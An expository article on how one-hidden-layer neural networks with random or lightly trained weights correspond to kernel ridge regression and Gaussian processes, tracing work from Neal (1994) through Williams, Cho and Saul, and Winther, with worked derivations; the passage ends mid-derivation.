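# Infinitely wide one-hidden-layer networks as kernel methods, and what this explains about generalisation

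## One-hidden-layer networks, kernels and ridge regression

A one-hidden-layer neural network outputs a weighted sum of many simple nonlinear units, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. A kernel method's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. If we draw the network's hidden weights at random, keep them fixed, and fit only the output weights with a penalty on their squares, the result is a kernel method. As the number of units grows, its similarity function approaches a fixed formula. Theorists have known versions of this since the 1990s, and more recently have used it to study why networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples can still predict well.

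### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one number:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Here m is the width, the number of hidden units. The input weights of unit j are the d numbers in w_j and the offset b_j. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the step function (1 for positive u, 0 otherwise) or the ReLU, max(u, 0). The output weights a_j combine the units, and the factor 1/√m keeps the sum about the same size as m grows. Many authors call this model a two-layer or shallow network. It has m(d + 2) weights, so a network with 1,000 hidden units that reads images of 784 pixels has 786,000.

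Training means choosing weights to suit n examples (x_i, y_i), where y_i is the label, the number that the network should return for x_i. The objective to minimise is

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖a‖².

The first term is the training error, and the second is an ℓ2 penalty, equal to a constant λ ≥ 0 times the sum of the squared output weights.

How hard it is to minimise the objective depends on which weights are free to change. If only the output weights are free, the hidden units keep their random weights, and their outputs are called random features. The function f is then linear in the unknowns a_j, and minimising the objective is a linear-algebra problem. If the input weights are also free, the hidden units can change and the objective is no longer convex (bowl-shaped). The usual method is then gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers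 the objective, but it has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point.

### The overfitting puzzle

Test error is the average of (y − f(x))² over new examples from the same source as the training data, and a predictor f generalises well when its test error is low. The lowest possible test error is the average variance of y given x, which is usually above zero because the same x can come with different labels. A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, giving zero training error.

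Statisticians have long advised against interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, while one with too many fits the noise in its sample, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook as saying that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. Theorems support this advice by showing that training error and test error stay close when the functions available to a learning method have limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary labels.

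The test error of very wide networks often does not follow the U-shaped curve. Belkin and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks of increasing width on 4,000 handwritten MNIST digits, with ten outputs, one per digit. An exact fit has to meet 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 conditions, and the network has that many weights at about 50 hidden units, which is where the interpolation threshold appeared. Beyond that width, adding units reduced the test error again.

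Limited capacity does not explain this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) starts from a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary deep networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks had low test error when trained on the true labels. A set of functions that can match random labels has large capacity. The theorems remain valid, since they leave open what happens when capacity is large, but they cannot explain the low test error. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, an interpolating classifier has zero training error and a test error of at least q, so no amount of data will close the gap.

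This behaviour is not very special to neural networks, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025). The paper reproduced it with a Gaussian process, a kernel-based model, which fitted noisy image labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well. That is a good reason to look for part of the explanation in kernels. Another is that kernel models are among the few in which theorists can rigorously characterise the rise and fall of test error, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports.

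The effect also has limits. Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, may take around a billion weights. Many networks for that task had fewer, so the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for them. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the work on harmless interpolation by neural networks concerns data with many more input dimensions than examples. We still need to explain why training a very wide network so often ends at a fit that predicts well, when most of the possible fits to its training data would predict badly.

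### Ridge regression

Choose p features of the input, collect them in a vector φ(x), and predict with a weighted sum f(x) = β·φ(x). Ridge regression picks the weight vector β that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − β·φ(x_i))² + λ‖β‖².

Let x be a single number with features φ(x) = (x, x²), and suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. Any β whose two entries add up to 1 fits it exactly, such as (1, 0) or (5, −4). For any positive λ, ridge regression has one solution, β = (1, 1)/(2 + λ), which predicts 2/(2 + λ) at x = 1, less than the label. As λ shrinks to zero, β approaches (½, ½), the shortest of all the exact fits.

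Gradient descent can reach the same solution without a penalty. If a linear model has more features than examples and training starts from β = 0, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

### Kernels

The same two features give a similarity between any two numbers x and y (here y is a second input, not a label):

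k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) = xy + x²y².

For instance, k(1, 2) = 2 + 4 = 6. A function of this kind is a positive-definite kernel. The formal definition requires only that k is symmetric and that the double sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is at least zero for every finite set of inputs and every choice of numbers c_i. An inner product of features always meets these conditions, because it is symmetric and the double sum equals the squared length of Σ_i c_i φ(x_i). Conversely, Aronszajn proved in 1950 that every function that meets these conditions is an inner product of some features, possibly infinitely many.

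Using k directly saves computation when there are many features. For 784-pixel images, the kernel (x·y)³ corresponds to about 80 million features, one for each product of three pixels, but evaluating it takes only one inner product of length 784 and a cube.

Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression in which the features appear only through k. Let K be the kernel matrix, the n by n table of values k(x_i, x_j). Let k(x) be the column of similarities between a new input x and the n training inputs, and y the column of labels. The prediction is

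f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. Put differently, f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y. To see it work, add a second example to the small problem above, x = 2 with label 4, and set λ to zero. The kernel matrix has rows (2, 6) and (6, 20), and solving the system gives α = (−1, ½). The prediction is then −(x + x²) + ½(2x + 4x²) = x², which passes through both points.

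Kernel ridge regression requires solving an n by n linear system, however many features there are. A direct solution takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n² (Harris, 2019, *Additive function approximation in the brain*). With a million examples, the matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 terabytes at double precision. With m explicit features, the time is closer to nm², plus nmd to compute the features, which is much faster when m is much smaller than n.

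### The RKHS norm and Gaussian processes

Each kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains every function that some weight vector of finite length represents. When features are redundant, several weight vectors give the same function. For example, if both features are x, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all give f(x) = x. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ measures the size of f as the length of the shortest weight vector that represents it, which is 1/√2 in this example. Kernel ridge regression finds the function in the RKHS that minimises training error plus λ‖f‖².

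A small norm means smooth, in a sense that depends on the kernel. For any two inputs,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖,

so a function of small norm changes little between inputs with similar features. Changing the features changes what counts as small. With features x and x², the function x² has norm 1. Shrink the second feature to x²/10 and the norm becomes 10, so the penalty on that function rises a hundredfold. For common kernels on d-dimensional inputs the norm measures derivatives, as Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, shows in a lecture on kernels. The exponential kernel penalises derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2, and the Gaussian kernel penalises derivatives of every order.

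An example from Belkin and colleagues connects this norm to the puzzle. They fitted curves exactly through ten points, using random ReLU features of a single input and choosing the shortest output-weight vector. That vector had length about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother. The extra features had enlarged the set of weight vectors that fit the points exactly, so a shorter one was available. Whether the smoother curve also predicts better depends on the true function. If that function is rough in the kernel's sense, preferring a small norm can hurt.

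A kernel can also give the covariance of a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For example, if β₁ and β₂ are independent standard normal variables, then β₁x + β₂x² is a Gaussian process with the kernel xy + x²y² from before. If we use a Gaussian process as a prior for the true function and observe labels with Gaussian noise of variance s², the average function given the data is the kernel ridge predictor with λ = s²/n. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) traces this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. We can therefore also interpret λ as an assumed level of noise. The two views differ when the RKHS has infinite dimension, because draws from the process are then rougher than the functions that kernel ridge regression returns and fall outside the RKHS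 with probability one.

### The correspondence between networks and kernels

If only the output weights a are trained, the hidden-unit outputs σ(w_j·x + b_j)/√m are m fixed features, and fitting a is ridge regression on them. At every width, this is exactly kernel ridge regression with the kernel (1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) σ(w_j·y + b_j). This kernel depends on the random draw of the hidden weights, but as m grows it approaches its expectation, the random-feature kernel k(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)]. Bach's lecture on neural networks calls such infinitely wide networks "kernel methods in disguise". If all the weights are trained, f is no longer linear in them, and the match to a kernel method is only approximate. It holds when the network is very wide and its weights barely move during training, so that f stays close to its linear approximation at the starting point. Gradient descent then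 acts like regression with a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which adds a contribution from the input weights to the one from the output weights.

In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay as they were at the start. In feature learning, the input weights move enough to alter the features, and no kernel fixed in advance describes the outcome. Which of the two occurs in a wide network depends on its width, the scale of its starting weights and the size of its gradient steps. Lavie and colleagues note that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, so a kernel's prediction about a fully trained network needs checking against that network's test error.

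## 1994 to 2009: networks with random weights are shown to have a limiting kernel

The limiting kernel first came out of work on how many hidden units a network should have. The usual advice was to keep the network small when data were scarce, so that it could not overfit. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Radford Neal (1994) argued that a Bayesian doesn't need this rule, because having fewer examples doesn't make the true function simpler. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. Conditioning on the data turns the prior into a posterior, and the prediction at a new input is the network's output averaged over the posterior.

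The hard part is choosing the prior, because a single weight means nothing by itself and nobody has beliefs about it. The important thing is the distribution over functions that random weights produce. Neal worked out this distribution as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, and found that it has a sensible limit with the right scaling. The law of large numbers gives the limiting kernel, and the central limit theorem gives the limiting distribution of the network's output.

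### The kernel at infinite width

Draw the input weights (w_j, b_j) of every hidden unit independently from one distribution, and fix two inputs x and y. The kernel of the finite network,

k_m(x, y) = (1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) σ(w_j·y + b_j),

is then an average of m independent random numbers with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers it tends to their expectation, which is the random-feature kernel k(x, y). The only condition is that this expectation is finite, and for that it is enough that σ(w·x + b) has a finite mean square at every input. Any bounded activation qualifies, and so does the ReLU if the input weights are Gaussian. The limit is again a positive-definite kernel, because an average of positive-definite kernels is one too.

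For example, let the input be a single number in [−1, 1] and let σ be the step function. Draw w as +1 or −1 with equal probability, and b uniformly from [−1, 1]. Each unit outputs 0 or 1, so the product of its outputs at x and y is 1 if the unit is on at both inputs and 0 otherwise. The kernel k(x, y) is therefore the probability that a random unit is on at both.

- If w = 1, the unit is on at x when b > −x. It is on at both inputs when b > −min(x, y), which has probability (1 + min(x, y))/2.
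- If w = −1, the unit is on at x when b > x. It is on at both inputs when b > max(x, y), which has probability (1 − max(x, y))/2.

The average of the two is

k(x, y) = 1/2 − |x − y|/4.

For instance, k(0.2, −0.3) = 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. A finite network estimates this number by the fraction of its m units that are on at both inputs. The standard deviation of this fraction is √(0.375 × 0.625/m), which is about 0.048 for 100 units and 0.0048 for 10,000, so each additional correct decimal place requires a hundred times as many units.

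### The output as a Gaussian process

Now draw the output weights a_j at random too, independently of each other and of the input weights, with mean 0 and variance 1. The output f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) then has mean zero. Its covariance between two inputs is

E[f(x) f(y)] = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_j E[a_i a_j] E[σ(w_i·x + b_i) σ(w_j·y + b_j)] = k(x, y),

because E[a_i a_j] is zero unless i = j. This holds at every width, even for a single hidden unit. Only the shape of the distribution changes with m. At any finite set of inputs, the list of outputs is 1/√m times a sum of m independent random vectors that share one distribution with mean zero and finite covariance. By the central limit theorem the list becomes jointly Gaussian as m grows, so f becomes a Gaussian process with covariance k.

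The factor 1/√m is equivalent to giving the output weights a variance proportional to 1/m. If the weights' variance stayed constant, the output's variance would grow in proportion to m, and if the weights' variance shrank faster than 1/m, the output would vanish in the limit. With the 1/m scaling, Bayesian learning with an infinitely wide network reduces to conditioning a Gaussian process on the data, and the mean prediction is the kernel ridge predictor.

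*The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) derives the same limit without the central limit theorem, in a way that connects it to the convergence of the kernel. If the output weights are Gaussian and the hidden units are held fixed, f is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is exactly a Gaussian process with covariance k_m at any width. When the hidden units are random too, the network is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible draw of k_m. Let K be the random matrix of values of k_m at some chosen inputs, and t any vector with one entry per input. The characteristic function of the outputs (the Fourier transform of their distribution) is E[exp(−½ tᵀKt)]. Because the exponential function is convex, this is at least exp(−½ tᵀE[K]t), the characteristic function of a Gaussian with the same covariance. The two are equal for every t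 only if K does not vary. The network is therefore a Gaussian process exactly when its kernel is not random, and the law of large numbers guarantees this in the limit.

At finite width the mixture has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the step example, each unit is on at a given x with probability ½. The kurtosis of f(x), which is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is 3(1 + 1/m), compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The difference is 10% with ten units and negligible with a thousand.

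The limiting process also shows what kind of function a wide random network tends to compute. In the step example, the variance of f(x) − f(y) is k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y) = |x − y|/2. A variance proportional to distance is characteristic of Brownian motion, the jagged path of a particle under constant small random pushes. A typical function from this prior is therefore continuous but has no slope anywhere. Neal showed that other activations and input-weight distributions give smooth functions, or fractional Brownian ones, for which this variance is proportional to a different power of the distance. The activation and the input-weight distribution alone determine the limiting kernel.

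### Where the Gaussian limit fails

The central limit theorem needs output weights of finite variance, but Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, also considered priors with infinite variance. The simplest case is the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + a²)). Its tails are so heavy that the average of m independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, so we scale the sum by 1/m instead of 1/√m to get a limit. In the step example, about half of the units are on at any input, so f(x) tends to a Cauchy variable at half the original scale. This limit has no finite variance, so it has no covariance function to serve as a kernel.

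With Cauchy weights, a few units also supply a substantial part of the output at every width, because the largest of m such weights is typically of order m. When the variance is finite, each unit's share shrinks to zero as the network widens. Functions drawn from the Cauchy prior have large jumps among many tiny ones, whereas the Gaussian prior gives a Brownian path. Neal thought a combination of Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors looked most interesting for networks with more than one hidden layer.

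The weights may also fail to be independent. In practice nobody knows the right variance for them, so a Bayesian would naturally put a prior on that too. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), explained why the central limit theorem then no longer applies. Suppose we draw a variance v at random and then draw all the output weights with variance v. The weights are independent once we know v, but if we don't know v, one large weight is evidence that v is large, and hence that the others are large too. The limit is √v times a Gaussian process, with the same random factor at every input, and that product is not Gaussian. A prior on the variance of the input weights likewise makes the hidden units dependent, and each value of that variance has its own kernel.

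Williams proposed integrating out the weights with the variances held fixed, then averaging over the variances. This requires sampling only a few variances instead of every weight in the network. It also lets the data influence the choice of kernel, though only within a family with a few adjustable parameters.

### The arcsine kernel

Williams described Neal's argument as an existence proof because it shows that a limiting kernel exists but gives no formula for it. To make predictions we need the expectation E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)] for every pair of inputs, and Williams computed it for two activations.

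One was the error function, erf(u) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᵘ exp(−t²) dt, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that closely resembles the tanh function common in networks of the time. Let the input weights be Gaussian with mean zero, variance s_w² for each entry of w and variance s_b² for b, and write q(x, y) = s_b² + s_w² x·y. Then

k(x, y) = (2/π) arcsin( 2q(x, y) / √((1 + 2q(x, x))(1 + 2q(y, y))) ).

The derivation puts a multiplier inside one of the two error functions and differentiates with respect to it. Integrating by parts then gives the derivative of an arcsine. With s_w = 10 and s_b = 2, the formula gives k(0.2, 0.3) ≈ 0.77 and k(0.2, −0.3) ≈ −0.12. The kernel can be negative because these units, unlike step units, can have outputs of opposite sign.

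For inputs far from the origin, the arcsine kernel is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between x and y. Points on opposite sides of the origin have a similarity near −1, because most S-shaped units with random weights are near +1 at one point and near −1 at the other. The kernel is not stationary. It depends on where x and y lie as well as on their difference, because input weights centred on zero give the origin a special role.

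Williams's other activation was a Gaussian bump, exp(−‖x − u‖²/2s²), whose centre u is drawn from a Gaussian. The resulting kernel is a Gaussian kernel in x − y, multiplied by factors that shrink as x and y move away from the origin. As the centres are spread ever more widely, these factors become constant, leaving exp(−‖x − y‖²/4s²), one of the standard kernels in statistics. But the bumps also become so sparse that the output weights would need unbounded variance to compensate, and Williams noted that the process would then no longer be Gaussian.

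Given a formula for k, predictions can be computed with linear algebra. The alternative in 1997 was Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior of a finite network by taking many random steps through the space of its weights, and it is hard to tell when it has taken enough. Williams remarked that, "somewhat paradoxically", computing with infinite networks may be easier than with finite ones.

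The central limit theorem suggests that the gap between a network with m hidden units and the infinite-width limit shrinks like 1/√m, but the constant depends on the weight variances. Williams tested how wide a network must be to match the limit, using error-function units and a single input. He drew the data from the limiting Gaussian process, with inputs from a standard normal distribution and the values of s_w and s_b used in the example above. For each data set he compared the Gaussian process's predictions with those of a finite Bayesian network, which he ran with a slightly modified version of Neal's Monte Carlo code. Roughly speaking, the finite network needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly, though the number varied a lot between data sets and ten were sometimes enough. The experiment covered only one set of variances and one input dimension, so the figure of hundreds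 is just a hint about the order of magnitude.

### Arc-cosine kernels for step and ReLU units

Twelve years later Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), gave formulas for a family of activations that includes the ReLU, by now the more familiar choice. They took standard normal input weights and no offsets b. For step units the random-feature kernel is

k(x, y) = (π − θ)/(2π),

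and for ReLU units it is

k(x, y) = ‖x‖ ‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π),

where θ is again the angle between x and y. (Cho and Saul define their kernels as twice these.)

The step formula can be derived without calculus. Only the part of w in the plane of x and y affects the signs of w·x and w·y, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. The directions with w·x > 0 form a half circle centred on x, and those with w·y > 0 form a half circle centred on y. These overlap in an arc of length π − θ, so the kernel is (π − θ)/(2π). It equals 1/2 for inputs that point the same way, 1/4 for inputs at right angles, and 0 for opposite inputs, since no unit is on at both. The ReLU formula comes from weighting the same arc by the sizes of w·x and w·y. At right angles it gives ‖x‖‖y‖/(2π). For inputs of length one, this is because w·x and w·y are independent standard normal variables, and the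 positive part of each, max(u, 0), has mean 1/√(2π).

Some of this was implicit in the earlier work. If step units output −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, their kernel becomes 1 − 2θ/π, the same as the arcsine kernel far from the origin, and Cho and Saul acknowledged the connection for the step case. They added the general family and observed that these kernels, unlike the Gaussian kernel, have no width parameter to tune. The ReLU kernel also preserves the size of its input up to a constant, since k(x, x) = ‖x‖²/2. An ordinary inner product does the same, but the ReLU kernel is far from linear in the angle.

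Cho and Saul tested the kernels in support vector machines, a kernel method for classification, on two sets of 28 × 28 grey-scale images that other researchers had built to favour deep networks. One task was to decide whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, with 12,000 training images, and the other was to decide whether a white region is convex, with 8,000. They also nested the kernels, feeding the features of one into the next for up to six levels, to imitate networks with several hidden layers. Error rates across all these variants ranged from 22.36% to 25.64% on the rectangles and from 17.15% to 20.51% on the convex regions. The best earlier results were 24.04% and 19.13% for support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, and 22.50% and 18.63% for deep belief networks, a type of multilayer network.

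The arc-cosine kernels were clearly competitive. But the lowest error on each set is the best test result among eighteen variants, and the nested kernels often did better than the plain ones. These results are therefore weak evidence for the kernel of a single hidden layer in particular.

### Objections from within the field

Neal was the first to express disappointment with the result. In the 1996 book version of his thesis, in a passage quoted by Pleiss and Cunningham, he calls the Gaussian process limit "disappointing" because infinite networks "do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'". Many people had found neural networks interesting because a hidden unit can learn to detect something useful in the input, such as an edge or a particular combination of measurements. In the Gaussian limit, each unit contributes a vanishing share of the output. Tiny adjustments to a great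 many output weights are enough to fit the data, and the input weights have the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior.

David MacKay raised the same worry in a tutorial at the 1997 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), where he asked, as *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015) quotes him, "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?" Gaussian processes were easier to use than Bayesian neural networks and often predicted as well, so researchers had begun to replace the networks with them. But a neural network has a finite number of highly adaptive basis functions, while a Gaussian process with a standard kernel has infinitely many fixed ones and was mostly used for smoothing. *Deep Kernel Learning* proposed combining a deep network with a kernel to keep the strengths of both. The combination outperformed standard Gaussian processes and plain deep networks on a wide range of data sets.

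Pleiss and Cunningham derived an exact form of the loss that troubled Neal and MacKay. At finite width the kernel k_m is random, and observing the labels shifts its distribution towards kernels under which those labels are likely. The mean prediction is an average of kernel predictors over this updated distribution, so it draws on many different RKHSs, with weights that depend on the data. As m grows, the distribution of k_m contracts to the single kernel k, and the labels can no longer affect the kernel. The variation of k_m around k is an error if the aim is to compute k, but it is also what allows a finite Bayesian network to adapt its kernel.

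Pleiss and Cunningham studied the effect in deep Gaussian processes, to avoid the complication that wider networks can also represent more functions. These models stack layers in which each unit is a Gaussian process, so even a width of one is enough to approximate any function. Pleiss and Cunningham fitted a two-layer model to noisy data from a function with one sudden jump. The model reproduced the jump at width 1 and did so less well at widths 16 and 256. In the infinite limit, where the kernel treats all parts of the input range alike, it could not fit the jump.

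They found a similar pattern in ordinary networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty. On data sets of at most 1,000 examples, networks with 16 or fewer hidden units had the best test performance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best width for sufficiently deep networks was around 500, and wider networks did worse. The pattern does not necessarily hold for networks trained with little or no penalty, which are the ones best known to improve with extra width. The experiments therefore support Neal's complaint about the Bayesian limit, but are less informative about the overfitting puzzle.

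### Winther's comparison of finite and infinite networks

In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (2000), Winther studied how many more training examples an infinitely wide network needs because it does not learn features. The labels come from a small network with d independent inputs of mean zero and variance one, and m hidden units with the error-function activation, with a little noise added to its output. Two Bayesian learners are trained on the same n examples. One is a Gaussian process with the arcsine kernel, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide network, and the other is a finite network that also has m hidden units. Winther calculated how the test error of each falls with n, using methods from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of very large numbers of interacting parts.

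For large d the arcsine kernel depends only on the inner product of the inputs:

k(x, y) = (2/π) arcsin( (T/(1 + T)) · x·y/d ),

where T controls how nonlinear the hidden units are. We can expand this in powers of x·y/d. The power s brings in features of order s, which are products of s different inputs, such as x₁x₂x₇ for s = 3. There are about d^s/s! of them, and the kernel treats them all alike, so whatever prior variance belongs to order s is split evenly and each feature gets a share of order 1/d^s. The Gaussian process starts to learn a feature only once n times this share is comparable to the noise plus everything not yet learned. Learning features of order s therefore takes a number of examples of order d^s. Theorists have since proved this pattern rigorously for kernel methods.

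With d = 30 there are 30 linear features and 4,060 cubic ones. The target is an odd function, with f(−x) = −f(x), so it has no quadratic features. Winther's theory also implied that the error of the Gaussian process does not depend on how many hidden units the target has, so a Gaussian process with this kernel does not benefit from the target being simple. In simulations with d = 10, the error for a target with 30 hidden units almost exactly matched the error for a target drawn from the Gaussian process itself, and the approximation remained very good even for a target with one hidden unit.

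When the number of examples n is small, the finite network behaves the same as the Gaussian process. All its hidden units have the same average weights and the network acts as a linear function, so it learns the linear features from a number of examples of order d. Winther's calculation predicts a sudden transition at about n = 2.51·d·m, where each hidden unit lines up with one hidden unit of the target and the network learns all the nonlinear features at once. For d = 30 and m = 5 the transition comes near 377 examples, about two and a half for each of the 150 input weights. The Gaussian process has far fewer examples at that point than there are cubic features.

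The amount of error that specialisation can remove depends on T. Winther's run with d = 30 used T = 1, and the arcsine formula implies that about 95% of the target's variance is then in its linear part. Both learners fit most of the target early on, and specialisation affects the last 5% or so. It could remove more error if the target were more nonlinear.

Winther explained the difference by entropy, by which he meant the number of functions that share the posterior probability. An infinitely wide network can represent the target, a network with five hidden units, exactly by giving all but five of its own units zero output weight. But it can also fit the examples in an enormous number of other ways, using small contributions from many units. The posterior spreads over all of them, and the probability of the simple solution vanishes. The finite network can represent far fewer functions, and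 with enough examples the right one dominates the posterior. Winther therefore held that limiting a model's complexity can help even in a fully Bayesian treatment, whereas Neal held that the only reason to limit a network's size is to save computation.

The evidence for the transition is mostly theoretical. Winther could not compute the exact posterior of the finite network, so he used a mean-field algorithm, which replaces the dependence between weights with Gaussian averages and solves the resulting equations iteratively. He ran it 25 times with d = 30 and m = 5. In individual runs the network switched abruptly to the specialised solution, but at a different n each time, so the averaged error curve declined gradually. The algorithm often stayed stuck in the unspecialised solution after the better one had become available, and it found the specialised solution only when Winther set two averages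 in the equations equal by hand. The runs support the existence of a switch much better than they support the figure of 2.51. Winther expected Monte Carlo methods to get stuck in the same way, which would make the benefit hard to obtain in practice.

The comparison also favours the finite network, because Winther gave it the right number of hidden units, the right noise level and the right prior. Neal had reported good results from large networks on small data sets, and saw no reason to believe that real problems need only a few hidden units. If he was right, real problems have no simple target for a small network to learn. Whether Winther's setup or Neal's view is closer to the truth depends on the problem, and we cannot tell from Winther's study because all its targets are small networks.

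Real inputs are also far from independent. Support vector machines with fourth-order kernels recognised handwritten digits well after training on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas the d^s rule with d = 400 pixels requires more than ten billion. Winther concluded that the images have an effective dimension of about 10, and that many pixels are strongly correlated or carry very little information. He suggested developing methods that first extract the few important directions, instead of classifying directly from the pixels.

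## What an ℓ2 penalty on the output weights does

A few lines of algebra show that an ℓ2 penalty on the output weights corresponds to kernel ridge regression. Unlike Neal's derivation of a kernel, this result requires neither a prior on the weights nor infinite width.

### The proof at finite width

Draw the m hidden units once and keep them. Let Φ be the n by m table whose entry in row i and column j is σ(w_j·x_i + b_j)/√m, the scaled output of unit j on example i. The network's outputs on the training inputs form the vector Φa, so the objective is

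(1/n)‖y − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)a = Φᵀy. For λ > 0 the matrix on the left has an inverse, and

a = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy.

This is the usual form of ridge regression, an m by m linear system with no kernel in sight. The kernel comes from factoring the expression ΦᵀΦΦᵀ + nλΦᵀ in two ways:

(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI).

Now multiply by the inverse of the first bracket on the left and by the inverse of the last bracket on the right:

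(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹.

So the same weights are also a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y. The entry of ΦΦᵀ for examples i and l is (1/m) Σ_j σ(w_j·x_i + b_j) σ(w_j·x_l + b_j), which is k_m(x_i, x_l), the kernel of the finite network. Writing K_m for this matrix and taking the inner product of a with the features of a new input x gives

f(x) = k_m(x)ᵀ(K_m + nλI)⁻¹y,

which is the kernel ridge formula with k_m in place of k. There is no approximation in this argument, and it holds whether m is smaller or larger than n.

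The prediction at x depends on finitely many kernel values, the n² entries of K_m and the n entries of k_m(x). As m grows, each tends to the corresponding value of k by the law of large numbers. Adding nλI to K_m keeps the matrix invertible for every m and in the limit, so the prediction tends to that of kernel ridge regression with kernel k. An error E in the kernel matrix changes the inverse by at most ‖E‖/(nλ)². This bound grows quickly as λ shrinks, so a smaller penalty requires a wider network for the same guarantee.

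The explicit formula requires squared error, but the reduction to a kernel holds for any loss on the training outputs, such as the logistic loss for classification. Any weight vector a is the sum of a linear combination of the rows of Φ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. A nonzero remainder would add to the penalty without changing the training outputs, so the remainder is zero at the optimum. The best a is therefore Φᵀα for some α, and with this substitution the objective depends on the features only through K_m.

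The scaling of the penalty is easy to get wrong because many authors write the network without the factor 1/√m, as f(x) = Σ_j η_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), so that η_j = a_j/√m. The penalty that matches the kernel is then λm Σ_j η_j², as Bach notes in the lecture on neural networks. Using the penalty λ₀ Σ_j η_j² with λ₀ held constant as the network widens is equivalent to setting λ = λ₀/m, which tends to zero, so the fit approaches interpolation.

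### The Bayesian reading and the limit of no penalty

Suppose the labels are network outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and give the output weights independent Gaussian priors of variance v. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density of a is

−‖y − Φa‖²/(2s²) − ‖a‖²/(2v).

Maximising this is the same as minimising the ridge objective with λ = s²/(nv). The expression is quadratic in a, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean is at its peak. The ridge solution is therefore the posterior mean given the hidden units, at every width. λ is larger when the labels are noisier or the prior is tighter, and smaller when there are more examples.

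Kanagawa and colleagues describe the same predictor as part of an exact interpolant. The interpolant uses a modified kernel, which equals k(x, y) + s² when x and y are the same observation and k(x, y) otherwise. It splits each label into a smooth part and a noise part, and the smooth part is the kernel ridge regression prediction.

If λ shrinks to zero and K_m is invertible, the weights tend to a = ΦᵀK_m⁻¹y. These fit every label exactly, because Φa = K_mK_m⁻¹y = y. They are also the shortest weights that do so. If a′ is another exact fit, then Φ(a′ − a) = 0, so a′ − a is orthogonal to every row of Φ and hence to a, which is a combination of those rows. By Pythagoras,

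‖a′‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖a′ − a‖².

The shortest weight vector a that fits the data exactly satisfies ‖a‖² = yᵀK_m⁻¹y. Shrinking λ to zero leads to this fit, and so does running gradient descent from a = 0 without a penalty, so both keep the preference for short weight vectors.

K_m is invertible only if there are at least n hidden units. With step units, at least one unit must also switch between any two training inputs. Otherwise the two inputs have identical features, and the network cannot fit them exactly when their labels differ.

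### The norm of a function

The shortest weight vector says little about what kind of function the fit is. To find out, set c_j = √m a_j. Then

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j) and ‖a‖² = (1/m) Σ_j c_j².

Both are averages over the hidden units. As m grows they become expectations, and the list of numbers c_j becomes a function c(w, b) that assigns an output weight to every possible hidden unit:

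f(x) = E[c(w, b) σ(w·x + b)], ‖f‖² = min E[c(w, b)²],
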